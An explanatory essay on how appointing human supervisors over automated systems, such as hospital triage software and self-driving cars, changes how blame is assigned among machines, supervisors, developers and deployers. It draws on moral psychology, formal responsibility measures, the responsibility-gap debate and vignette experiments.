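# How human supervision shifts blame between machines and the people who oversee them

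## The basic terms of supervision and blame

Human supervision of machines means giving a person the job of watching, approving or correcting what an automated system does. Hospitals, carmakers, armed forces and software companies rely on it, and some laws now require it, mainly as a safeguard against the machine's mistakes. It also affects who gets blamed when a mistake gets through, because observers can fault the person who had the job of checking as well as the machine and its maker. Psychologists, philosophers and lawyers have studied how blame is distributed in these cases.

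In an invented case, a hospital uses software to rank emergency patients by how urgently they need a doctor. A man comes in with back pain because his aorta, the body's main artery, is tearing, but the software ranks him low. The nurse assigned to check the rankings, who also has several other jobs that evening, leaves his ranking unchanged. Three hours later, the man dies in the waiting room.

Any of four parties could be at fault. The system (the supervised agent) produced the wrong rank, and the nurse (the supervisor) did not catch it. A company (the developer) built the system, and the hospital (the deployer) put it into use and decided how many nurses would check it. Before assigning blame, most people will want to know whether the ranking took effect only after the nurse approved it, whether the nurse could see the man's blood pressure, and how long the nurse had for each patient.

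### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for a supervisor's position have long been used in the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robots into three groups. With a human in the loop, a robot can select targets and use force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without human input. People now use the same terms for automated processes of every kind. DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026) describes them as direct involvement, oversight and absence.

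In the hospital, the nurse is in the loop if a rank enters the queue only after the nurse approves it. The nurse is on the loop if ranks enter the queue immediately and the nurse can change them from a screen. Humans are out of the loop if nobody looks at individual ranks.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes "in" from "on" the loop by the person's causal role. A human is in the loop if the process yields no decision without that person's act, and on the loop if the person can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. Someone whose sign-off is compulsory is therefore in the loop, however routine the sign-off has become. If the nurse who "let the rank stand" was in the loop, the nurse did something, and the low rank would not have taken effect without it. If the nurse was on the loop, the nurse failed to do something, and the rank took effect by default.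 The paper also counts a person who reviews the logs the next morning as on the loop, since that review can correct the system's later behaviour, although it comes too late to help the man with the torn aorta.

Knowing that someone was in the loop tells us little about how well they checked. Human Rights Watch classed a weapon as fully autonomous even with an operator on the loop if the supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively out of it. Baum and Laux similarly argue that someone who clicks "approve" on everything without exercising judgement is in the loop but isn't overseeing anything. They say an overseer must have the preparation and be in a position to notice trouble and intervene.

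The same problem has turned up with AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sets out five levels. At the fourth, the user is an "approver" whom the agent consults only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs permission. The paper lists meaningless approvals as an open problem at this level. At the fifth, the user is an "observer" with activity logs and an emergency off switch. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that ordinary users of agents now also oversee them, and that many approve so many prompts that they stop paying close attention.

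We need a separate term, capacity to prevent, for whether someone had the time, information and skill to stop the harm. A nurse who must approve every rank but has four seconds for each may have less of this capacity than a nurse who only watches a screen on a quiet night.

### Autonomy

"Autonomy" is a confusing term because writers use it in different senses. Engineers generally mean that a machine can work without human guidance towards a goal that someone else has set. Philosophers usually mean something stronger, the capacity to set one's own goals, and *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020) calls the engineers' notion "oddly weak" by comparison. The triage system might be autonomous in the weaker sense. The hospital set the goal of seeing the sickest patients first, and the system chose the means by working out from past records which signs to weigh and how heavily. It did not choose the goal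 itself, as it would have if it had decided to prioritise waiting times instead.

Human Rights Watch used "autonomy" in yet another way, to mean a machine's ability to operate without human supervision. That definition suits weapons, but here it would mean that adding a supervisor reduces a machine's autonomy by definition. It is better to treat autonomy and supervision as separate, because a system may still choose its own means under constant watch, and a timer makes no choices even when nobody is watching it.

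### Who must watch the road

Driving has the most exact scheme for dividing work between a person and a machine. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, defines levels from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere). Most disputes about supervision concern Levels 2, 3 and 4.

At Level 2 the car steers and controls its own speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and step in when the system cannot handle something. At Level 3 the car does all the driving within set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person in the driver's seat need not watch the road but must be ready for a takeover, the moment when control passes from machine to human, either because the car requests it or because something has plainly broken. At Level 4 nobody has to be ready, because the car brings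 itself to a safe stop if the system fails or reaches the limit of its conditions. The person inside is a passenger and may be asleep. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US road safety agency, summarizes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "system drives, you ride".

A Level 2 driver is roughly a human on the loop, but also does part of the driving, because the driver is responsible for spotting hazards. The occupant of a Level 4 car is out of the loop. Level 3 doesn't fit these terms well, because the driver doesn't have to watch the road but must be ready to take over when alerted.

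The levels affect blame because they change what counts as neglect. A person who reads a message at the wheel neglects a duty at Level 2, but at Level 3 does nothing wrong until the car requests a takeover. At Level 4 the person has no such duty. SAE International defines these roles by the design of the system, not by what people actually do, so a driver who stops watching the road while using cruise control still has the driver's role. The levels define who should be watching, but other evidence is needed to show whether people can sustain their attention.

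### Cause, duty, blame and liability

Someone who says the nurse was "responsible" for the man's death could mean several things, and the nurse could be responsible in one sense but not in another.

They might mean causal responsibility, the extent to which someone or something brought the outcome about. The system has some of this, and so does the nurse if the rank needed the nurse's approval. But a cause need not be at fault. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an article on criminal law, describes a guest who breaks a valuable vase because a running child knocks him into it. He is part of the cause but is not to blame, because he had no control over what happened. He would also be blameless if he could not have known that the vase was there. Similarly, the nurse would be part of the cause but not to blame if a broken sensor had shown a healthy blood pressure and any careful nurse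 would have approved the rank.

They might instead mean the duty attached to a role, which exists before anything has gone wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this prospective responsibility, as opposed to the retrospective kind that we assign when we judge people for what they did. The nurse has the duty to check from the start of the shift. A nurse who carries it out perfectly may still lose the patient, and one who ignores the screen all evening breaches it even if the system gets every rank right and no one is harmed.

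Blame is the judgement that someone is at fault for a harm. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* separates it from the earlier step of asking a person to answer for what happened. Someone who damages a parked car owes the owner an explanation even if the steering failed without warning, but if the explanation is good enough, blame does not follow. The nurse will also have to explain the approval, and "I had forty patients and could not see the blood pressure readings" might be a good enough answer.

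Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm or to suffer punishment for it, and it does not always fall on whoever is to blame. Suppose the nurse was simply careless. In many countries the hospital, as the nurse's employer, would have to compensate the family even if it had hired and trained the nurse well and so was not at fault. The nurse may not have to pay anything, despite being at fault.

Criminal law often requires more than carelessness. In English law, for example, a person who negligently breaks something deserves blame but does not commit criminal damage, because that offence requires intention, knowledge or recklessness. Some other offences require no fault. English law has made it a crime to cause polluting matter to enter controlled water, even for those who could not reasonably have known they were doing so, so a hospital with a leaking drain could be guilty even if it had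 taken every reasonable care.

The triage system fits only some of these categories. It can be a cause, but it has no money to pay and, as Human Rights Watch observed of robots, nobody can punish it. People disagree about whether software can deserve blame. In an experiment, "the machine's blame" means how responsible people rate the machine when researchers ask them. These ratings are evidence of how observers judge the machine, but they don't settle whether it is a fit target for blame.

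### The moral crumple zone

A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. The term comes from *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) and is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, at the expense of the nearest human.

Elish posted a first version of the paper on moral crumple zones in April 2016, basing the idea on press and official accounts of real accidents. The term covers more than scapegoating, because the way an organisation divides work between people and machines can make the operator look like the only faulty part even when nobody has chosen someone to blame. Elish does not think that every automated system has a moral crumple zone.

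To call someone a moral crumple zone is to judge that the blame is misplaced. The term applies if the newspapers blamed the nurse even though the nurse had only four seconds per patient and no vital signs to look at. It would not apply if the nurse had plenty of time and all the readings but spent the evening on the phone, even if the newspapers were just as harsh. An experiment that finds heavier blame for supervisors therefore demonstrates a moral crumple zone only if it also shows that those supervisors lacked the capacity to prevent the harm.

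### Two claims that can come apart

Elish's metaphor combines two claims that need separate evidence, that the person absorbs the blame and that the technology escapes it. A study could test both by comparing a hospital where the nurse had to check the rankings with one where the nurse worked nearby but had no such job, keeping the death and the system's error the same. Observers would blame the nurse more in the first hospital if the first claim is true, and would blame the system less there if the second is true.

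The second claim does not follow from the first. How much someone is at fault depends on what that person did, knew and could control, and another person's fault does not usually change any of that. Everyday talk of "sharing" and "shifting" blame makes it sound as if every death came with a fixed amount of blame to hand out. Suppose two caretakers each padlock the same fire exit, neither knowing about the other, and people die behind it. Neither caretaker is less to blame because the other lock would have held the door anyway. In the same way, the nurse may be badly at fault for approving the rank, and the developer may still be as much at fault for a poor system as if there had been no nurse.

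One could argue, however, that the system is less responsible when the nurse is in the loop, because a wrong rank then does nothing until the nurse approves it. This assumes that a cause carries less responsibility when it is not enough by itself to do harm, and philosophers disagree about that. Even if the assumption is right, the system's share shrinks because its error needed help to do harm. It would shrink just as much if a faulty timer had released the ranking automatically, with no nurse to blame.

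The evidence can also support one of the two claims without the other. In the triage experiment reported in *In the loop, out of sync*, ratings of the nurse changed with the supervision arrangement, while ratings of the AI system stayed about the same.

Money differs from blame because the family's loss has a definite size, so whatever the hospital pays towards it, the developer normally does not have to. A trial that divides damages will therefore show a trade-off even if the jurors blame the developer no less than before. Researchers can build the same trade-off into an experiment by asking people to split 100 points of blame among the parties. Any points added to the nurse must then come from another party, but that could be the hospital or the developer rather than the system. If people rate each party on its own scale, they can blame the nurse more without blaming anyone else less.

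## Theories of why supervision moves blame, and when it should

Psychological theories of how people assign blame for a bad outcome help to explain why having someone supervise a machine would change where the blame falls. Whether people should judge this way is a separate question. Computer scientists have a formal definition of responsibility that helps with it, and philosophers have argued about how much control a person must have over a machine to be at fault for what it does.

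### The path model of blame

*A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes how people assign blame by answering questions in a rough order. In its "path model", an observer notices an event that breaks a norm, such as a patient dying unseen in a waiting room, then asks whether a person or group caused it and, if so, whether they meant to. If they did, the observer considers their reasons. If they didn't, as in most failures of supervision, the observer blames them only if he or she thinks they had an obligation to prevent the harm and were able to.

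In the hospital where the nurse merely works nearby, few people would list the nurse among the causes of the man's death, since plenty of others, including the porters and the other patients, also failed to correct the ranking. But in the hospital where the nurse has to check the rankings, leaving the ranking alone looks like letting the man die. Malle and colleagues count omissions of this kind as events that involve an agent. They also think that even a modest causal role is enough for people to go on to the later questions, so a supervisor who contributed little to a death can expect much the same scrutiny as one who contributed a lot.

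The appointment most directly affects the nurse's obligation. It doesn't affect intention, since the nurse didn't want the man to die in either hospital. People often know from someone's role what that person ought to prevent, as they know that dentists ought to prevent their patients' pain. Malle and colleagues expect observers to settle obligation before capacity because obligation takes less information to judge. A job title may be enough to establish that the nurse should have caught the error, but judging whether the nurse could have caught it requires facts about knowledge, skills, tools and opportunities.

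Appointing a nurse to check the rankings doesn't give the nurse any more time or information, but it may lead people to assume that the nurse had enough of both, because they wouldn't expect a hospital to ask for a check that nobody could do. A person who reads only that "a nurse reviewed the ranking" may never learn that the nurse had four seconds per patient. An override button on the nurse's screen can strengthen this impression because it is a very visible precaution, even if the nurse had no way of knowing when to press it. Malle and colleagues cite an experiment by Creyer and Gürhan (1997) in which people blamed a driver more for a freak accident when the researchers drew attention to a precaution, putting on a seat belt.

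Capacity can also add to obligation, because someone who knows about a risk may have a duty to take special care. Training a hospital's nurses to recognise the software's typical mistakes makes them better supervisors, but it also gives observers two reasons to blame them when they miss one, because they were better able to catch it and may have had a greater duty to do so.

There is good evidence that people seek information in roughly this order. Guglielmo and Malle gave participants short descriptions of bad events and let them ask for more information. Participants mostly asked first who caused the event and then whether it was intentional. If it was unintentional, they often asked whether someone could have prevented it, though they also asked about background details and other people's involvement. In a second version, the researchers offered them particular kinds of information, and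 the order held even when participants had only two seconds to accept or refuse each offer.

There is less evidence about obligation. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that most studies use stories in which the agent plainly had a duty, so these studies can't show how much the duty affects blame. The exceptions suggest that it matters considerably. Hamilton (1986), for example, reported that people higher in a hierarchy have stronger obligations to prevent bad outcomes and get more blame when those outcomes occur. Still, obligation was the step with the least direct evidence in 2014, even though it is the step that appointing a supervisor changes most.

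In a more recent test, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault for accidents involving generative AI among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the system. The jurors also answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, had an obligation to prevent it and had the capacity to do so. Among parties that had caused harm unintentionally, the one with more "yes" answers on obligation and capacity received at least as much fault as the other in 84.0% of pairs, compared with 57.6% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. But parties with identical answers received shares within ten points of each other in only 37.3% of pairs, compared with 26.9% after shuffling. The path model is therefore much better at predicting who will get more of the fault than how much each will get. None of the parties was a supervisor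 in the strict sense, but the result makes it reasonable to expect that a nurse who acquires an obligation will rank higher in share of fault.

The model gives less reason to expect people to blame the software less. It has no step at which people subtract one agent's blame from another's, so appointing a nurse would reduce the software's blame only by changing people's judgments about the software. They might decide that the nurse's approval was the real cause of the man's wait, or that catching unusual cases was now the nurse's job. People may also not have blamed the software in the first place. Malle and colleagues say that a fit target for blame must be able to understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them, which is why people don't blame infants. If a dog bites a child in a park, people look for the owner. Someone who thinks of triage software in the same way will look for a human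 to blame whether or not the hospital has appointed a nurse to oversee it.

### Why the machine looks less free

An AI system that weighs evidence and picks an answer can seem to be making choices. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of why people might still hold the human in a team responsible. We tend to blame people less if they were following orders or had a narrow job, because they had less freedom to do otherwise. An AI system always works under such constraints, since people choose its training data, set its goals and limit what it may do. Its human teammate seems to be the one who can question an answer, consider the context and overrule it.

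They tested this in four studies about bank-lending teams whose harmful mistake could not be traced to one member. Participants held the human more responsible when the other member was an AI system than when it was a second human. Ratings of the teammate's autonomy helped explain the difference statistically, but ratings of how much of a mind it had did not. People may therefore excuse an AI system because they think it has little room to choose, even if they are impressed by its ability to think.

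These studies compared an AI teammate with a human one, not a supervised AI system with an unsupervised one. They help explain why a machine seems less free than a person, but they don't show whether supervision makes it seem less free. It might, because a nurse who can overrule the software reminds people that the software's decision isn't final. But the triage experiment in *In the loop, out of sync* gives this idea little support, since ratings of the AI system were about the same with and without a supervisor.

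### Blame that comes before the evidence

In the path model, people gather evidence and then blame. *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000) argues that the order is often closer to the reverse. In its "culpable control" account, people do consider how much control someone had, asking whether the person chose the behaviour freely, whether the behaviour caused the harm, and whether the person wanted or foresaw the harm. But they also react immediately to the event and the people in it, often without noticing, and a negative reaction affects how they handle the evidence. They may exaggerate the person's control, accept weaker proof, or look for facts that support the blame they already want to assign. Alicke calls this blame validation.

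Suppose a newspaper reports that the nurse was on the phone to a bookmaker that evening. According to Alicke, readers who dislike this will tend to overestimate how easily the nurse could have spotted the torn aorta. If the newspaper reports that the developer's chief executive had joked about patients, the same readers may decide that the software did most of the harm. Culpable control therefore predicts that blame moves towards whoever provokes the worst reaction, who may not be the supervisor. It also predicts some bias towards blaming humans, because Alicke thinks that people generally overestimate how much of what happens is under human control.

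Alicke's account also suggests why supervision might lower the machine's blame: a later cause can reduce an earlier agent's control over the outcome. If one person carelessly drops a cigarette on some leaves and another then spills petrol on the fire, the first person has less control over how large the fire becomes. A nurse's approval could similarly reduce the software's control over the outcome. The comparison is weaker for a nurse who is on the loop and fails to intervene, since that nurse adds no new cause. Alicke also cites research in which people gave more weight to early events in a chain when each event led directly to the next, which would suggest more blame for the software, because its mistake came first.

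Psychologists disagree about how strong blame validation is. In one experiment in Alicke (1992), *Culpable Causation*, participants read about a driver who had an accident while speeding home. They named him as the main cause more often if he was hurrying to hide cocaine than to hide an anniversary present for his parents. Alicke took this as evidence that disapproval distorts judgements about causes. Malle and colleagues reply that participants could have reasonably guessed that the man with the cocaine drove faster or less carefully. They also point to a review by Robbennolt (2000), which found only a weak average correlation (0.17) between how bad an outcome was and how much people blamed the person who caused it.

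Monroe and Malle tested this more directly by giving people new information after an initial judgement. Participants lowered their blame in response to excuses as readily as they raised it in response to damaging facts, which is hard to explain if they were set on blaming someone. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, still hold that people revise the evidence to fit an early suspicion. *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to Malle and colleagues, takes a middle position, in which blame and judgements about causes repeatedly influence each other.

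This dispute matters for supervisors who had no real chance to prevent the harm. If the path model is right, telling people about the four seconds should reduce the nurse's blame a good deal. If Alicke is right, the explanation may come too late to make much difference. The social side of the path model implies another disadvantage for the nurse. According to *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, communities expect people who blame someone to justify it with evidence. It is easy to say "It was the nurse's job to check," and it takes much longer to explain how the screen's design made checking impossible.

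### A formal measure of responsibility

None of these theories measures how responsible the nurse and the software really are. Two computer scientists, Chockler and Halpern (2004), offer a definition for this in *Responsibility and Blame*. They start with the familiar test for a cause, whether the outcome would have happened without it. This test gives odd results when there were more causes than necessary. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, no single vote made a difference, yet it would be strange to say that nobody's vote helped the candidate win.

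Their solution is to count the smallest number of other things, k, that would have had to be different for this one to change the result. Its degree of responsibility is then 1/(k + 1). In the 11–0 election, five other people would have to switch sides before one voter's choice would decide the result, so each voter scores 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each vote for the winner decides the result, so k is 0 and each of the six voters scores 1. Anything that was not a cause scores 0.

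The same arithmetic works for supervision. Suppose first that the man dies only if the software ranks him too low and the nurse misses the mistake. Either a correct ranking or an alert nurse would have saved him with nothing else changed, so the software and the nurse each score 1. Chockler and Halpern give the same score to each of two children who throw rocks at a bottle that takes two rocks to break.

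Now suppose there are two nurses and the ranking takes effect if either approves it. Both approve. If the first nurse had refused, the second nurse's approval would still have put the man at the back of the queue. The first nurse's choice matters only if we also imagine the second nurse refusing. That is one change, so k is 1 and the first nurse scores 1/2, as does the second. With ten such nurses, each would score 1/10. But the software still scores 1, because if it had ranked the man correctly, there would have been no mistake for anyone to approve.

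Finally, suppose that either nurse can veto the ranking and both miss the mistake. Each nurse could have saved the man whatever the other did, so both score 1, and so does the software. Adding more nurses wouldn't lower anyone's score, since a hundred people who each failed to use a veto would all score 1.

The scores add up to 2 in the first two cases and 3 in the last. An organisation can reduce each supervisor's score by adding people whose approval is unnecessary, but not by adding people who could each have stopped the harm. The software scores 1 in every case because, under this definition, anything necessary for the harm is fully responsible, even if something else was also necessary. This conflicts with the argument that a machine is less responsible when its error needs a human's help to do harm.

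The software's score would fall if a second source made the same mistake. Suppose the hospital runs two triage programs, a low rank from either one sends a patient to the back of the queue, and both rank the man low. Each program then scores 1/2. A nurse who independently ranked the man low would also lower the software's score to 1/2, if that ranking alone would have made him wait. But the nurse would then be acting as a second triage system rather than supervising the software.

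Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their score. They note that it ignores a person's intentions and the other options that person had, both of which matter morally. It also ignores the size of a contribution. If one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can hold only 999, both get the same score. They suggest that weights could be added to fix this.

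The score also depends on how we describe the situation. If we treat the two nurses whose approvals were interchangeable as a single "review team", the team scores 1 because it could have stopped the ranking by refusing it, even though each nurse scores 1/2. Adding approvers therefore reduces each employee's responsibility but not the department's. Timing can matter too. If the first nurse's approval released the ranking and the second nurse's arrived a minute later, the second was not a cause and scores 0. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, regards this dependence on description as an advantage because it makes people argue about which description fits the facts instead of what "cause" means.

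### What the supervisor believed

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) built a model of people's intuitive judgements on this definition, but they stress that causal responsibility doesn't automatically imply blame. Chockler and Halpern likewise define blame separately. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. The man with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But all ten knew the same thing when they fired, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

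An agent's degree of blame is the average of its degrees of responsibility in the situations it thought possible before acting, weighted by how probable it thought each one was. Suppose the nurse approves rankings alone and believes that one low ranking in 200 hides a dangerous condition that will kill the patient if nobody notices it. The nurse's degree of responsibility would be 1 in that case and 0 in the other 199, where no harm occurs. The nurse's degree of blame for approving is therefore 1/200, even though the nurse's degree of responsibility for the man's death turned out to be 1.

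That seems too lenient if the nurse could easily have known more. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame is 0 if it is judged by what the doctor believed. But a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have taken the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high if it is judged by what the doctor would then have believed. Capacity to prevent enters the formal model here, because the nurse's degree of blame likewise depends on what the nurse could have found out. If the man's blood pressure was one click away and would have raised the nurse's estimate of the danger to one in two, the nurse's degree of blame rises to 1/2. If the screen didn't show it and the nurse had no time to fetch it, it is hard to say that the nurse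 should have believed anything else, and the figure stays at 1/200.

Using what the nurse believed after the man died would also be possible, and would give a figure close to 1. Chockler and Halpern point out that different legal theories have used all three sets of beliefs. Anyone who learns of the death first, as a newspaper reader does, can easily use the last set without meaning to.

Supervision can also lower someone else's blame by changing what that person believes will happen. If the developer expects one low ranking in 200 to be dangerously wrong, and expects nurses to catch nine of every ten such mistakes, the developer's degree of blame for releasing the software is 1/2,000 for any one patient, instead of 1/200. Two nurses with vetoes who rely on each other are also less to blame. Both are fully responsible if a patient dies, but each had some reason to think the other would prevent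 it.

But this works only if the expectation was reasonable. If the developer should have known that nurses would have four seconds and no access to patients' vital signs, and would catch almost nothing, its degree of blame goes back up to nearly 1/200. A supervisor who can't supervise therefore doesn't excuse the people who built or deployed the system, at least if they had reason to know this. One could also apply the formula to the software, using the probabilities it calculates in place of beliefs, but the result wouldn't settle whether software can be at fault.

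### The responsibility gap

If the machine can't be at fault and no human knew enough to be at fault, perhaps nobody is to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. *In the loop, out of sync* attributes the strong version of the idea to Matthias (2004) and Sparrow (2007). In the paper's summary of the argument, machines that learn behave in ways that are impossible to predict, even in principle, and it is unjust to blame people for what they could not have predicted. So unless people constrain them suitably, such machines will do some harm that nobody can justly be blamed for.

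Sceptics include Königs (2022) and Tigard, whose 2021 paper is titled *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. According to the same summary, which cites Königs on this point, Köhler and colleagues argue that the ordinary standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed gaps. The triage case shows why this is plausible, since negligence doesn't require foreseeing the exact accident. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that the software would misread this man's back pain. But the hospital could predict that it would misread somebody's, and still gave the job of catching such errors to one nurse with several other duties.

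The disagreement is about whether knowing of a general risk is enough to make someone responsible for the harm. Where a system has a known error rate, the sceptics seem to have the better argument, because the people who deploy it can decide in advance what to do about the errors. A responsibility gap is more plausible when a system causes a kind of harm that no one had reason to expect. Even then, the problem may be "responsibility abundance", an idea Nyilasy and colleagues cite from Kiener (2025), in which so many people might be responsible that nobody can say clearly who is.

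Even people who believe in responsibility gaps accept that the right kind of human control prevents them. A hospital that appoints a supervisor to close a gap will always have a named supervisor, but it may not have that kind of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for what they call meaningful human control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond reliably to the reasons that the relevant people would consider morally decisive. The second, tracing, requires that the system's behaviour can be traced back to at least one person who understands its capabilities, limits and likely effects.

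Suppose the triage software gives no weight to a sudden drop in blood pressure, which any emergency doctor would treat as decisive. The software fails the tracking condition, and having a nurse approve its rankings every four seconds does not change that. It also fails the tracing condition if no one at the hospital or the developer, including the nurse, knows what it is bad at. Software that ranks patients without a nurse's approval could meet both conditions if it responded to the right signs and an informed doctor had decided where to use it.

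Neither condition therefore depends on a person's position in the loop, and tracing may identify someone other than the supervisor. If the doctor who chose to buy the software was the only one who understood its limits, tracing identifies that doctor rather than the nurse. The conditions help to find a human who can fairly be held to account, but they don't determine whether the machine is less at fault when there is such a person. Experiments can test whether ordinary observers care about tracking and tracing.

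### Accepting a job without the means to do it

Supervisors usually know they are supervisors, and most agreed to it. If the nurse agreed to check the rankings but had only four seconds per patient and no vital signs, does that agreement make it fair to blame the nurse for missing the torn aorta?

One reason to think so is that people can be to blame for losing control, which Alicke calls "process control". A man who starts a fire by locking himself out of the house with an appliance running can't excuse himself by saying that the door was locked. Similarly, under the Model Penal Code in American criminal law, people can't plead duress if they recklessly got into a situation where it was probable. By the same reasoning, a nurse who took the job knowing that nobody could check rankings at that speed can't use the lack of time as an excuse.

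This argument applies only if the nurse knew about the problem and had a real choice. A nurse who discovered it halfway through the first shift did not take the job on recklessly, and one who would have been dismissed for refusing had little choice. The man outside his house locked the door himself, whereas the hospital decided how many patients the nurse would check and what the screen would show. If people deserve blame for creating the conditions in which nobody has control, the hospital deserves more of it than the nurse.

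A nurse who knew all this and could have refused was wrong to accept a job that gave patients and colleagues a false sense of safety, or wrong to keep quiet about it. That fault is separate from missing the torn aorta, and it would be the same if every patient that evening had survived. Four seconds was still too little time to diagnose a torn aorta. In the path model, blame for an accident requires both an obligation and the capacity to meet it, and agreeing to supervise creates only the obligation.

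Lack of control can excuse people in positions of responsibility from blame without making those positions meaningless, because they can still be held liable. The law sometimes imposes liability on people who lacked control, as with the hospital whose drain leaked. A society may have good reasons to make a particular person pay, such as encouraging caution or compensating victims, and people can agree in advance to bear that cost, as insurers do. But agreeing to pay doesn't make someone careless if they took as much care as the conditions allowed.

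The nurse's agreement to look for mistakes also doesn't reduce the blame on the software or its developer, because it didn't give anyone else permission to make more mistakes.

### What blaming the machine can reveal

People sometimes blame the machine, which is the reverse of a moral crumple zone. Social scientists have usually regarded this as scapegoating. If a hospital says that "the algorithm made the decision", it draws attention away from the people who designed the algorithm, bought it and decided how to use it. On this view, blaming software is at best a mistake and at worst a way for powerful institutions to escape scrutiny.

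In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) agree that an AI system can't be morally responsible, because it lacks intention, moral understanding and the ability to make amends. But they think the scapegoating view developed around older, rule-based software, where investigators could trace a failure to a particular bug, and that it gives institutions little guidance on what to do with the public's anger. They think institutions should treat blame of AI as evidence about where an arrangement of people and machines has gone wrong.

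They sort this blame into three kinds. Ignorance appears in complaints such as "I don't know how it works", and suggests that the designers or deployers failed to explain the system. Diminished control appears in ones such as "I couldn't change what it decided", and suggests that the system took authority away from people who should have had it. Condemnation is the judgement that the system crossed a moral line, for instance by putting lives at risk. It calls for changing the standards for the system's design and use, as well as a technical repair.

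Supervisors' complaints about diminished control are especially useful. If the nurse says that the software wouldn't accept a correction, that is a claim about whether the nurse could have prevented the death, and the hospital can check it by examining the software, though someone who expects scapegoating may hear only an excuse. A hospital that blames the nurse and closes the case loses this information, and the next nurse will have the same problem.

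Killoran and Park's opinion piece does not test whether each kind of complaint goes with the kind of failure they assign to it. If blame ratings for a machine stay about the same whether or not anyone supervises it, as they did in the triage experiment, then we can't tell from those ratings whether a human could have intervened. People's explanations may be more informative, but they will also need checking, because if Alicke is right, some people will decide they dislike the machine first and find reasons afterwards.

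The scapegoating view is still right that an investigation should not stop at the machine or automatically blame the people overseeing it. Killoran and Park discuss a 2023 lawsuit in which families of dead patients allege that the American insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm to deny care that doctors had approved. The company denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made all the coverage decisions. If the families are right about the algorithm, blaming it alone would excuse the people who chose to use it. Blaming the reviewers instead would be fair only if they had the time, information and authority to overrule it.

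## Experiments that vary how closely a machine is supervised

Most of the evidence on blame and supervision comes from vignettes, short invented stories in which something goes wrong. Researchers write versions of a story that differ in one detail, such as whether a nurse had to approve the software's rankings, and randomly assign each participant to read one version. Participants then rate how responsible each party was, often from 0 to 100. Because the assignment is random, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a large enough gap between their average ratings probably comes from the detail that changed.

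Vignettes are a practical way to vary the supervisor's job while keeping the death and the machine's error fixed, because real accidents don't differ in only one respect. But readers finish the story in a minute or two, already know that someone died, and never sit through the hours of uneventful watching, so they probably overestimate how much attention a supervisor could have paid. Vignettes are therefore a poor guide to what supervisors deserve but a better one to how observers react, since people who read about an accident in a newspaper often know just as little.

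### The test driver who looked at her phone

In an experiment by Copp, Cabell and Kemmelmeier (2021), 310 people read about Kate, a professional test driver with 10,000 trouble-free miles in self-driving cars. Kate is looking at her phone when her car hits and kills a pedestrian who is crossing the road illegally, a story modelled on the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. In one version, the company has said that its technology needs a driver who pays attention at all times. In another, it has said that the technology doesn't need this. A third version leaves the matter out, and in a fourth the self-driving mode is off. The researchers then ran the experiment again with 260 new participants and a few changes. These were the average responsibility ratings out of 100:

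| Version of the story | Kate, first experiment | Company, first experiment | Kate, second experiment | Company, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company requires oversight | 74 | 52 | 60 | 59 |
| Company does not require oversight | 61 | 64 | 50 | 57 |
| Story does not mention oversight | 63 | 60 | 64 | 58 |
| Self-driving mode is off | 74 | 40 | 65 | 34 |

In the first experiment, requiring oversight raised Kate's responsibility rating by 13 points and lowered the company's by about the same amount. Participants rated each on a separate scale and could have given both 100, but the two ratings added up to roughly 126 in one version and 125 in the other, as if a fixed quantity of blame had moved from the company to Kate.

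The second experiment confirmed only the result for the supervisor. Kate's rating was again higher when the company required oversight, this time by about 10 points, but the company's rating was no lower. It was about three points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. Participants' views on punishment also differed between the experiments. In the first, 33% wanted the company's chief executive held criminally responsible when oversight was required and 49% when it wasn't. In the second, the figures were 55% and 48%.

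Copp and colleagues couldn't tell which experiment to believe about the company. They had moved the starting point of the rating sliders from 50 to 0 between experiments, but doubted that this explained the difference. A change to the story seems a more likely explanation. In the first experiment, only the version without required oversight mentioned that the car was in the final phase of its development. A company sounds reckless if it sends out an unfinished car and tells the driver there is no need to watch it, which could explain some of the extra responsibility participants assigned to it. The second experiment left that phrase out, so it is a better test of whether requiring oversight reduces the responsibility assigned to a company, and it found no reduction.

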